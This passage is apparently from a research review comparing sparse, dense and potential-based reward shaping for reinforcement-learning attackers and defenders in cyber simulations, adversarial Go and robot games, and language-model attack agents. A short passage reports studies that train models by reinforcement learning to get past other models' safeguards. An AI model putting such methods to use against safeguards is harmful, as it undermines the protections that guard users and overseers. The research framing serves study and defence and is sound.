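The three rewards that did badly in Yawning Titan consist entirely of penalties, so the problem might have been that they were negative, not that they were dense. Bates and colleagues tested this on the 10-node network. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, which gives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, and they changed the dense negative reward to give +1 for each uncompromised node. Episodes have a fixed length, so neither change affects the ranking of policies.

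The reward's sign made little difference. With the attacker moving first, all 25 agents with the shifted sparse reward were optimal, as with the original. The dense positive agents scored 1.49 without decoys and 1.64 with them, close to the dense negative agents (1.57 and 1.82) and well above the optimal 0.90.

In a further experiment, Bates and colleagues tried adding five different constants to every reward and at first found large effects. These arose because, in the standard PPO software, the network that predicts returns and the network that chooses actions share a limit on the size of each update. Adding a constant makes the predicted returns larger, so their errors use up most of the limit and the policy barely changes. After the researchers gave the two networks separate limits and did some tuning, nearly all agents found the optimal policy in the two fixed move orders, whatever the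 constant. With a random order and decoys, agents with the largest shift in reward still did worst, at 4.98 compared with 2.02 to 2.69 for the others.

This detail might also explain part of the main result, because the original comparison used the standard software. The dense negative agents averaged about −490 to −1,030 per episode, while no sparse positive agent could score above 100, so some of the dense agents' trouble may have come from the larger scale of their rewards. Scale probably isn't the whole explanation, since DQN has no separate policy network and DQN agents still did better on average with sparse rewards.

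The dense negative reward is also an odd example of a reward that sets the wrong goal, because it subtracts the number of compromised nodes at the end of each step, which is almost the ground-truth score. It ranks policies nearly correctly, yet agents trained with it did badly, so the problem seems to be in training. The Yawning Titan results are therefore good evidence that the simpler rewards were easier to learn from, but little evidence that dense rewards set the wrong goal. MiniCAGE is a better test of that. Its agents trained with the default reward came close to those trained with sparse rewards on average, and did better on impacts and worst cases.

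Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) had already shown, in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, that such training can be sensitive to the scale of the rewards. They tried to improve defenders in CAGE 2 by changing the reward, and trained 15 agents for each variant. Against an attacker that explores every subnet, agents trained with the original reward scored −17.0 over 100 steps. Dividing every reward by ten lowered the score to −43.7, even though it can't change which policy is best, while multiplying by ten made no significant difference. Neither change had much effect against an attacker that heads straight for its target.

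Most of the other changes had little effect. Adding a reward of 0.1 for steps without a penalty raised the score against the direct attacker from −16.0 to −15.5, and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states gave slightly worse averages against both attackers. The study was inconclusive about whether shaping helps. It scored every agent on the original CAGE 2 reward, so it couldn't have revealed a fault in that reward. It also described the reward as sparse, whereas the 2026 study uses it as its example of a dense reward.

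### From defenders to attackers

Bates and colleagues caution that their defenders start each episode in or near the goal state, a clean network, so even an untrained defender can earn the sparse positive reward within a few steps. An untrained attacker starts far from its goal, so the defenders' results don't show that it could start learning from a reward for success alone.

Once defenders trained with the sparse negative reward had learned to avoid losing the whole network, they rarely received the penalty and had no reason to improve further. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, they ended up with an average reward of 0.0 per episode while the attacker held an average of 9.3 nodes. An attacker rewarded only for success rarely receives its reward at the start of training, but receives it more often as it improves.

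The objections to arbitrary reward values and to evaluating an agent on its own training reward also apply to attackers. Bates and colleagues compared only a few dense rewards, in simulation. They didn't test potential-based shaping, and they leave open whether a designer could construct it for a defender that sees only part of the network.

### Adversaries trained on wins and losses

More direct evidence about attackers comes from games. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against fixed opponents in contests between simulated robots. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the opponents had needed.

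In one game, the victim has to run past the adversary to a finish line. The best of five adversaries won 86% of episodes without ever standing up, compared with 47% for an ordinary opponent. It lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the victim stumble. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the victim, the victim won 99% of the time, so the adversary had evidently been winning by confusing the victim. Bonuses could have suppressed this strategy, because a designer would naturally reward a blocker for standing, approaching the runner and making contact, and this adversary did none of those things.

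The same reward also kept working after the victim changed. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary in the same way, and it won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. A bonus designed around the first adversary's strategy might have made it harder for the new one to learn this.

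An adversary could learn even when early wins were rare. In the running game, opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of episodes, yet training produced the 86% adversary. In a penalty shoot-out, the same kinds of opponents won 30% to 50%, so an untrained adversary would have had many wins to learn from. The method did worse in sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match. Adversaries won 62% and 45% against two of the three humanoid victims, less than ordinary opponents did, and performed poorly against four-legged robots. None of these experiments included an adversary with bonuses, so they show that a reward for winning can be enough, but not that it works better than adding bonuses.

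Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They judged the adversary by its win rate and didn't explicitly optimise its margin of victory. A reward for winning wasn't enough on its own, because an untrained adversary almost always loses to KataGo. They therefore began with early, weak versions of the program and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. The adversary's network also learned to predict things such as the opponent's next move and who would own each point on the board, which let it learn something from lost games. These predictions sped up learning but weren't used to choose moves.

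The resulting adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they lose to amateur players. They win by luring KataGo into specific blunders, so a bonus for playing good Go would probably have kept them from finding this strategy. The case also shows that a designer can make early training easier without rewarding specific tactics, by changing the opponent or training the network to predict other things as well.

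KataGo's developer later added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary still won 65% of games against one retrained version, and another won 56% against a later version that searched much more deeply. Both adversaries began as copies of an earlier successful one, so they didn't have to find their first wins from scratch.

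Some later comparisons favour extra rewards. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) reports that adversaries given bonuses for exploration, such as reaching unfamiliar states, outperformed a baseline on nine sparse-reward tasks. It also warns that, late in training, these bonuses may distract the adversary from harming the victim.

The most direct challenge comes from Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025). In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, they had a language model write shaped rewards for each victim, then compared the resulting adversaries with ones trained by Gleave and colleagues' method, in which the reward depends only on winning or losing.

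| Task | Win or loss only | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo wrestling, humanoid robots | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Blocking a runner | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Penalty shoot-out | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Highway merge | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Highway exit | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Highway cut-in | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Attackers trained with shaped rewards had a higher success rate in all six tasks, and success rate is a fair measure because it doesn't depend on the bonuses. This counts against any general claim that attackers do better without shaped rewards. The size of the advantage is less certain. In the running game, the attacker trained on win-or-loss rewards succeeded 51% of the time, far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for their best attacker, so the baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be.

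The shaped rewards also benefited from a search. In each of up to four rounds, the language model wrote four candidates, Jiang and colleagues briefly trained an adversary on each, and the model chose the best using training records that included success rates. The resulting sumo reward combined terms for standing upright, controlling the ring and destabilising the opponent with bonuses for the outcome, and shifted its weights as the adversary won more often. Few hand-designed bonuses are searched for this way. The model would have had a good chance of dropping a candidate that raised the adversary's reward but not its success rate, which addresses the objection that errors in a shaped reward stay hidden.

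## The case for rewarding progress as well

Researchers who add rewards for progress still want the agent to succeed. They argue that an attack needs many correct steps in a row, that an agent acting at random seldom completes them all, and that security experts already know which steps matter. An expert may not know the best attack on a particular network but can usually say, for instance, that an intruder needs a foothold in one subnet before it can enter the next. If the agent is rewarded for gaining that foothold, it doesn't have to discover by luck that the step is necessary.

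Rewarding a step is safer when every successful attack has to take it. If every route to the target runs through a certain subnet, a bonus for entering it can't favour a worse route over a better one, although the agent might still linger there or keep re-entering to collect the bonus. A bonus for a tactic that only some successful attacks use, such as distracting the defender, can push the agent towards a worse attack.

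### Rewarding an attacker stage by stage

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) rewarded simulated attackers for both kinds of step. They used CybORG, the software that runs CAGE 2. In CAGE 2, the attacker tries to get from an employee's computer to the operational server and disrupt its service.

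By default, this attacker earns what the defender loses, apart from the defender's penalty for restoring machines. It therefore earns reward for each machine it controls and for disrupting the server, but nothing for scouting. It can also keep earning reward from machines that bring it no closer to the server. Potteiger and colleagues consider this reward uninformative because it mostly reflects which machines the attacker has compromised, while an effective attack requires several stages over a long time.

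Their replacement uses a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions that the simulator checks at each step to track the attack's progress. The first stage rewards the attacker for finding an enterprise server while holding administrator rights on an employee's computer, and then for exploiting that server. The next stage rewards the same progress from the enterprise subnet to the operational server, and the last rewards repeated disruption of the service. The attacker receives the main reward when part of a stage changes status, for example from running to complete, and a second reward while that part stays complete.

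In some scenarios, the attacker also had new actions. One flooded a machine with traffic to distract the defender, and another was an exploit that the defender detected 10% of the time instead of 95%. Where flooding was available, the tree began with an extra stage that required the attacker to flood at least three of the network's 13 machines.

The defenders were CardiffUni, which won the CAGE 2 competition, and KEEP, a newer defender. The table gives the share of an episode's 100 steps on which the attacker disrupted the server. In the last column, the attacker also received information about which stage it had reached.

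| Defender | Attacker's actions | Default reward | Progress reward | Progress reward and stage information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | Original | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | With flooding | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CardiffUni | With stealthy exploit | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CardiffUni | With both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | With flooding | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
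| KEEP | With stealthy exploit | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | With both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The progress reward did much better in seven of the eight settings. Success is measured separately from the training reward, so the attackers can't have inflated it by collecting bonuses. The training budgets also look equal, because Potteiger and colleagues list a single set of training settings, which amounts to 1.25 million steps per run.

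One weakness is that each figure comes from the best of only four runs, chosen by success rate. This can hardly explain a gap as large as 0.03 to 0.65, but it means the figures don't show how often training with the progress reward fails. It also means that differences of a few points, including most of those between the last two columns, may be noise. The stage information seems to have helped mainly during training. With both new actions available, attackers that had this information learned faster on average, and their final success against KEEP was 14.5% higher.

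The experiment also doesn't compare a progress reward with a reward for success alone. The default reward is for controlling machines, so it is already fairly dense, and the attackers trained on it learned to earn it. Defenders lost more points to them than to CAGE 2's two scripted attackers, but they seldom disrupted the server. The results are strong evidence that a reward for getting closer to the target works better than one for controlling machines. Someone who favours rewarding only success could accept this and argue that the default reward is another badly chosen dense reward.

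The flooding stage illustrates the risk of rewarding a tactic. An extra action can't lower the best score an attacker could achieve, because the attacker can ignore it. Yet attackers with the progress reward did worse against CardiffUni when flooding was added to the original actions (0.58 against 0.65) and worse against KEEP when it was added to the stealthy exploit (0.60 against 0.73). One possible reason is that the tree rewards no later stage until the attacker has flooded three machines. Having more actions to choose from may also have slowed learning. Flooding did help when the attacker had no stealthy exploit, raising success against KEEP from 0 to 0.42.

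Against KEEP with the original actions, the progress reward didn't help the attacker disrupt the server at all. KEEP still lost 42.1 points per episode against the attacker with stage information, compared with 14.9 and 16.8 against the scripted attackers. The attacker seems to have made progress without ever finishing, although some of the lost points may be penalties for restoring machines. It would have looked successful if Potteiger and colleagues had measured only points.

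Better attackers are also useful for training defenders. After KEEP trained against the attackers with stage information, their success fell from 0.43 to 0 with flooding, from 0.71 to 0.08 with the stealthy exploit, and from 0.63 to 0 with both. KEEP became only slightly worse against the scripted attackers. But it had trained against all of these opponents, so the test doesn't establish how it would do against a new one. The method also needs an expert to design the tree by hand, which Potteiger and colleagues call its main limitation.

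### Faster learning and better attacks

Supporters often say that progress rewards make training faster and steadier. Shahid, Ishum and colleagues make this claim in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025), about a simulated contest between an attacker and a defender over a machine with 10 to 15 ports, three to seven of them vulnerable. The attacker has to send enough requests to a vulnerable port, at least 300, before the defender stops it by limiting traffic, setting traps or closing ports. It earns 100 for a successful exploit and loses 80 for hitting a trap, with smaller penalties for other actions.

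Shahid and colleagues trained both sides with raw and shaped rewards. They report that shaping made training converge faster and with less variance, but could also change the agents' behaviour. When they raised the required number of requests to 400, attackers succeeded less often and learned more slowly, and rewards for incremental progress partly offset the slower learning. They warn that such rewards need careful tuning to avoid biasing the policy.

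All of this is qualitative. Shahid and colleagues give no figures comparing raw and shaped rewards, don't say how behaviour changed, and average their results over an unspecified number of runs. Their account doesn't show how large the benefit was, or whether the attackers with shaped rewards won more often.

In the standard setting, the defenders kept the attackers' win rate near zero. An attacker that converges faster but still almost never wins has gained little. The size of the penalty for traps may be part of the problem, and rewards for progress could hide this without fixing it. If each attack ends in either success or a trap, attacking has a positive expected reward only when it succeeds more than 80/180, or about 44%, of the time. An attacker that succeeds less often does better by scanning ports indefinitely, with a penalty of 0.125 per scan.

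A cleaner test is to remove the progress reward and change nothing else. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) did this in *David vs. Goliath* with a model trained to get past another model's safeguards, and its success rate on held-out tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. The environment verified success independently of the judge that scored progress. A related study, *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026), used five training runs per condition and identified dense rewards and longer episodes as the main drivers of success. However, the dense reward did better against only two of four unprotected target models, and the measure of success relied on the same similarity score as the reward.

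### Keeping the reward for winning fixed

Combat games allow a more controlled comparison. In SMAX, a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, a team of agents fights a scripted team. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of ten trained with three different rewards. All three include the same bonus for winning. The dense reward adds credit for damage to the enemy at every step, the second adds credit for each enemy defeated, and the sparse reward adds nothing.

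This setting suits progress rewards because a team must defeat every enemy to win, and no enemy can be defeated twice. The reward for defeating each enemy equals the bonus for winning divided by the number of enemies, so a winning team receives as much for defeating the enemies one by one as it does for the victory.

Even here, the bonuses can favour the wrong team. Suppose a team gets 1 for a victory and 0.1 for each of the ten enemies it defeats, with no discounting and no penalty for losing. A reckless team that always defeats nine enemies and then loses scores 0.9. A more careful team wins 30% of its fights, scoring 2 each time, and defeats three enemies in each of the others, scoring 0.3. It averages 0.81, so training would favour the reckless team, which never wins. If the bonus per enemy were halved, the careful team would average more, 0.555 against 0.45.

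The experiment is well designed. Osman and colleagues measured win rates separately from the training reward, and their standard protocol gives each method ten runs of 80 million steps. In SMAX and in a second game, where agents have to connect pairs of points on a grid without crossing paths, changing the reward made far more difference than changing how the researchers described the goal to a method that learns without rewards. They plot the results for each reward and conclude that small changes to a reward can cause large drops in performance, but they draw no conclusion about which reward is best.

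This conclusion counts against choosing a reward by intuition, and it also applies to designers who reward only success, because theirs is one of the rewards compared. The training settings for SMAX came from earlier work. If that work tuned them for the game's default dense reward, they may have put the sparse reward at a disadvantage. In a separate set of grid-navigation tasks, where the extra terms were only small penalties for time and collisions, agents reached the same final performance with and without them.

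The method without rewards also challenges the case for bonuses, because it offers another way to learn from failed attempts. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, give the agents a description of the goal and train them to predict which later states their actions lead to. After a lost fight, the agents can treat any state they reached as if it had been the goal and learn how to get there. They then choose the actions that seem most likely to lead to the real goal.

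This method was compared with others that had access to the same sparse reward in five StarCraft scenarios. In four, it was the only method that ever succeeded, and in the fifth it almost tripled the win rate. So when standard training fails with a sparse reward, a different learning method may work without added bonuses. Osman and colleagues' method, which builds on this one, roughly matched agents trained with dense rewards in SMAX and did better than them on the path-connecting game. With 23 agents on that game's largest grid, it succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the dense reward. Dense rewards still did better in tasks with continuous movement, such as steering a robot.

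However, designers still describe progress to some extent. In SMAX, the standard description of the goal is that the enemy team's total health is zero, so a team that has halved the enemy's health can see that it has moved towards the goal, much as it could with a reward for damage. But the agents receive no reward for stopping halfway. Osman and colleagues also tried coarser descriptions, such as the share of visible enemies still alive, and these worked reasonably well. None of these experiments involved network attackers, whose goals may be harder to describe in terms of what the agent can observe.

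### Bonuses for exploration

A bonus can encourage an agent to explore without favouring a tactic an expert recommends. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* tests four such bonuses on adversaries that try to make a trained victim fail. They reward the adversary for covering many states evenly, reaching states that were rare throughout its training, luring the victim back towards its starting state, or acting differently from its own past policies.

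In the running game that Gleave and colleagues used, a bonus for rare states raised the adversary's win rate from 59.64% to 83.91%. In the penalty shoot-out, it raised the rate from 47.02% to 56.96%. The bonus doesn't count towards wins, so these are real improvements over the baseline, Gleave and colleagues' method. In the running game, the baseline adversary collapsed on the ground and failed to block the runner, while the one with the bonus learned to intercept it.

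Part of the apparent benefit may come from a weak baseline, as with Jiang and colleagues' shaped rewards, because Gleave and colleagues' best adversary won 86% of its running games without any bonus. But the victims and training details may differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The other experiments include nine sparse-reward tasks in which the adversary makes small changes to what a simulated robot observes. The table gives the victim's average score for some of these tasks, so lower numbers mean a better adversary. Without an attack, the victims score between 0.91 and 0.99.

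| Task | No bonus | Even coverage | Rare states | Luring | Differing from past policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Four-legged running | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Navigating four rooms | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

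The claim that exploration bonuses beat the baseline on all nine tasks depends on picking the best variant for each task. On average, two of the four bonuses helped, one made no difference and one made the adversary worse. The luring bonus was by far the best in the walking task, where the adversary trained with it defeated the victim after a tenth of the training budget, but it was useless or harmful in the other three tasks shown. The published spreads describe variation between test episodes, not between training runs, so it is hard to tell how many of the smaller differences would recur if training were repeated.

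The bonuses mostly hindered the agent on tasks where the baseline already did well, such as four-legged running. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in Atari games, which are also unrelated to attacks. Novelty bonuses often work very well when the game's own rewards are hard to find, but when those rewards are easy to find, the agent explores unnecessarily and does worse than it would without the bonus.

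Both studies respond by adjusting the weight of the bonus during training. For adversaries, the weight is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ starts at 0 and never goes below it. If the adversary's performance against the victim falls from one update to the next, λ rises by the size of the fall times a constant η, and if performance improves, λ shrinks in the same way. With η = 5, for example, a fall of 0.1 in the win rate raises λ from 0 to 0.5 and cuts the weight of the bonus from 1 to 0.67. The aim is to let the adversary explore freely at first and then make sure that the bonus doesn't keep it from winning.

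In the four-room task, this correction made the luring bonus more effective, reducing the victim's score from 0.74 to 0.22. In the walking task, it instead raised the victim's score from −0.04 to 0.80, almost as high as with no bonus. The correction responds only to the adversary's latest gains and losses, so it may also weaken a bonus that would have helped the adversary later.

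## The case for bonuses that cannot outweigh success

A designer can also restrict a bonus from the start, instead of correcting its weight during training. On this view, a bonus is acceptable if its form or size keeps it from replacing the goal. For example, the designer might subtract all the agent's bonuses by the end of the episode, or give the agent a small bonus only once it has succeeded.

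### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping makes the agent pay its bonuses back. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which should rise as the agent gets closer to success. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A step to a better state earns a bonus, and a step back incurs a penalty of roughly the same size. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that these bonuses and penalties leave the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer assigns to the states.

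To see why, suppose an episode visits the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N. The discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an episode that never ends, as long as the potentials are bounded, because γ^N shrinks towards zero. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

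In the earlier example of circling between hosts, the agent needs three moves and then a final action worth 10, with γ = 0.95. Suppose the four hosts on the route have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the end of the episode has a potential of 0.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Second move | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
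| Third move | 2 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.767 |
| Final action | 3 | 0 | −3 | −2.572 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

The return for going to the goal is therefore 8.57, the same as without a bonus. An agent that moves back and forth between the first two hosts gains 0.95 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 0.95 and the round trip returns 0. This circling would still return 0 if the designer multiplied all the potentials by 100. A plain bonus per move made circling the better policy whenever the bonus was above 0.5.

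Klassen adds that the result also covers imperfect policies. The value of every policy from any state s falls by exactly Φ(s), so a policy that was 0.5 short of the best one is still 0.5 short. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where rewards stop.

Ng and colleagues also claim that the potential-based form is necessary, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. It means that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, would make a suboptimal policy score best in some environment, and a designer can't rule this out without assuming more about the environment. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the original proof relied on specially constructed environments to show this.

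A bonus that isn't potential-based may still leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's environment. A bonus of 0.3 for every move between hosts isn't potential-based, yet going straight to the goal still scores best in the example. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. The potential-based form is most useful when the designer doesn't know the environment well enough to check a simpler bonus.

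### Potentials at the end of an episode

The proof depends on the final potential being zero. Otherwise, the term γ^NΦ(s_N) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when the episode ends.

Suppose the four hosts have potentials of 0, 4, 8 and 12, and a defender catches the agent just as it arrives at the last one. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero on capture, the agent keeps 12γ³, or 10.29. That is more than the 8.57 it would get for succeeding, so the best policy is to get caught at the last host.

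Grześ gives a similar example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. Agents trained with this shaping prefer the state with no reward for any γ above about 0.1.

His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when the agent runs out of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Omitting the bonus on the last step, as he had suggested earlier, doesn't work because the agent keeps everything it collected before then. In the table above, dropping the final −3 would leave a successful agent with an extra 2.57, and this amount could be different if the agent finished in another state.

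Setting the potential to zero at the end matters just as much when several agents learn at once. Grześ shows that potential-based shaping can change a game's equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone, if the game stops after a fixed number of steps. Other researchers had proved that shaping preserves these equilibria. In Grześ's example, two agents can end up with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10, and a large enough potential on the −10 outcome turns it into an equilibrium. A designer who trains attackers and defenders against each other could create such an equilibrium by accident.

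### Potentials as initial estimates

The bonuses can help even though they cancel out. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why for value-based methods. It compares a learner that receives the bonuses with one that doesn't but whose initial estimates of the return are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts throughout training.

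The first move of the example illustrates this. The learner with bonuses starts with all estimates at zero. The move earns no ordinary reward and a bonus of 0.95, so the error in its estimate is 0.95. The other learner gets no bonus, but it starts with an estimate of 1 for the second host. Discounting reduces this to 0.95, so its error is also 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1, both learners raise their estimate for the move by 0.095.

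In a given state, the two learners' value estimates differ by the same constant for every action. Most value-based agents choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, so this difference does not affect their behavior. Potential-based shaping is therefore like giving the agent an initial estimate of which states are promising, which experience can later correct, whereas a plain bonus continues to add to the reward however much the agent has learned.

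The best potential for each state would be its true value under the best policy, as Klassen notes. In the example, these values are 8.57, 9.03, 9.5 and 10. With these potentials, every step of the best route scores 0 once the ordinary reward is included, and every mistake scores less. Moving back from the second host to the first scores −0.88, and wasting a step on the last host scores −0.5. The agent could learn the whole route by comparing single steps. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice the potentials are rough guesses.

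Klassen describes two guesses from the experiments of Ng and colleagues, in grid worlds where each step scores −1. The simpler one divides the distance to the goal by 0.8, because a move succeeds 80% of the time, and makes the result negative. The other is for tasks with five subgoals that the agent must complete in order:

$$\Phi(n) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here n is the number of subgoals completed so far and t is the estimated number of steps for the whole task. For an intrusion with five stages and about 20 steps, the potential would start at −18 and rise by 4 with each stage. This potential encodes the same expert knowledge as the stage-by-stage rewards of Potteiger and colleagues, but an agent can't gain extra reward by losing a stage and completing it again.

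A poor guess can make learning slower than no guess. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as fast as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the time before the agent first reaches the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates it hasn't yet lowered. The potentials of 0 to 3 in the example guide the agent in the right direction, but they are all below the true values, so they don't encourage this kind of exploration.

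### Limits of the guarantee

Attack agents rarely see the whole state, which makes potential-based shaping harder to use in practice. The cancellation still works if the simulator computes potentials from the true state, because it depends only on adding and subtracting the same numbers. But suppose two servers look identical to the agent and only one holds the target data. If the potentials reflect this, taking over one server earns more than taking over the other. The agent can't use this difference in reward to choose between them, so the difference mostly adds noise to training.

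The designer could instead calculate potentials from what the agent has discovered, but each state must then keep the same potential. If the code rescores an earlier state after a scan reveals something new, the amount subtracted for that state no longer matches the amount added.

Under partial observation, a planner often looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Potentials can influence its choice only if they are non-zero at the last of those steps. Grześ reports a proof by Eck and colleagues that shaping with such potentials preserves the best policy only in the limit, as the number of steps grows without bound.

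Many useful bonuses depend on the agent's history, such as a bonus of 1 for each host it visits for the first time. The designer can make this bonus potential-based by adding a list of visited hosts to the state and using the number of new hosts visited so far as the potential. The whole amount is then subtracted at the end of the episode. In the earlier example with ten extra hosts within reach, a once-only bonus made the detour score higher than the direct route. With the subtraction, the detour returns 5.13 and the direct route 8.57. However, an agent that can't observe or remember how many hosts it has visited can't predict the subtraction. Potentials that change during training, for example because the designer updates them from data, can also be safe, under conditions that Grześ describes as mild.

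Shaping can't make an agent permanently favour a tactic for its own sake. If the state records that the agent used a stealthy exploit, the designer can reward this at first, but the shaping subtracts that bonus later. This is the purpose of the method, so a designer who wants stealth even where it doesn't improve success should include that preference in the main reward.

The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which training may never find, as in the small *RECREG* ablation. For example, with γ = 0.95 and a potential of −18, an agent that does nothing for a step receives a bonus of 0.95 × (−18) + 18 = 0.9. Idling forever earns a discounted total of 18 in bonuses, the same as every other policy, so in theory it has no advantage. But an agent that has never seen a success may still learn to idle, at least if no step penalty offsets the bonus.

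Potential-based shaping has no effect on some language-model attackers. Group-relative training, as Kong and colleagues used it, compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. All the attempts start in the same state, so without discounting, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every total and to the average, which leaves the comparison unchanged. The bonuses could help only if the training method gave individual steps separate credit.

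### Bonuses for successful attempts only

A designer can also pay a bonus only when an attempt succeeds, so that the agent cannot circle for bonuses without ever reaching the goal. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a language-model attacker with 4 billion parameters. The attacker starts with an ordinary account on a Linux test machine and must gain root access (full administrative control). Success is verified using a random secret in a file that only root can read. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on another model's successful attempts.

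Normann and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding particular attack tactics. They also lacked a reliable check of partial progress that would work for every type of weakness. Their bonuses therefore concern only efficiency. With both bonuses, a successful attempt scores

$$R = 1 + \Big(1-\frac{H}{20}\Big) + 0.1\Big(1-\frac{C}{540}\Big)$$

and a failed one scores −1. H is the number of rounds the agent needed, where a round is one response from the model together with the commands it triggers. C is the time in seconds that the model and its commands took, with a cap on each call. Neither bonus can fall below zero. The other three versions of the reward leave out the round bonus, the cost bonus or both. Every version also subtracts 0.05, at most once per attempt, for an invalid or missing command. The worst success thus scores 0.95, far above any failure.

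The two bonuses have different weaknesses. The number of rounds is only a rough measure of effort, because an agent can run several commands in parallel within one round. The time measure counts each command separately, but it also depends on how busy the servers are. Normann and colleagues set the 540 seconds at about twice the 99th percentile of successful attempts in a timing test. As a result, nearly all successes receive a time bonus between 0.05 and 0.1, which separates them only slightly.

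The researchers trained an agent with each version for 1,000 steps and tested it every 100 steps on machines whose passwords, file names and other details hadn't appeared in training. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded within 20 rounds on 76% of these tests. The table shows success rates from 100 test runs per checkpoint.

| Reward | Best checkpoint, within 5 rounds | Best checkpoint, within 20 rounds | Best checkpoint, within 60 rounds | After 1,000 steps, within 20 rounds |
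|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 50% | 88% | 90% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| With cost bonus | 67% | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 87% | 79% |

At the best checkpoints, the differences in success rate within 20 rounds are too small to mean much. An increase from 88% to 90% is two extra successes in 100 runs, and choosing the best of ten checkpoints inflates every version's score. Rewarding the outcome alone was evidently enough to improve an agent that already succeeded most of the time. The bonuses seemed to make the agent faster, since all three bonus versions succeeded within five rounds in a higher share of runs.

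The results after 1,000 steps are more worrying for the round bonus. Success was 8 points lower with it in both comparisons (75% against 83% without the cost bonus, and 79% against 87% with the cost bonus). Each gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and the two combined are about 2, so variation in the test runs alone is a possible but not very likely explanation. Training runs also vary, and Normann and colleagues don't state how many random seeds they used for reinforcement learning, though they confirmed their supervised settings with three. If each reward had only one training run, differences between runs could explain some or all of the gap. The evidence that the cost bonus helps is weaker, because its 4-point advantage in both comparisons is only about 1 standard error when combined.

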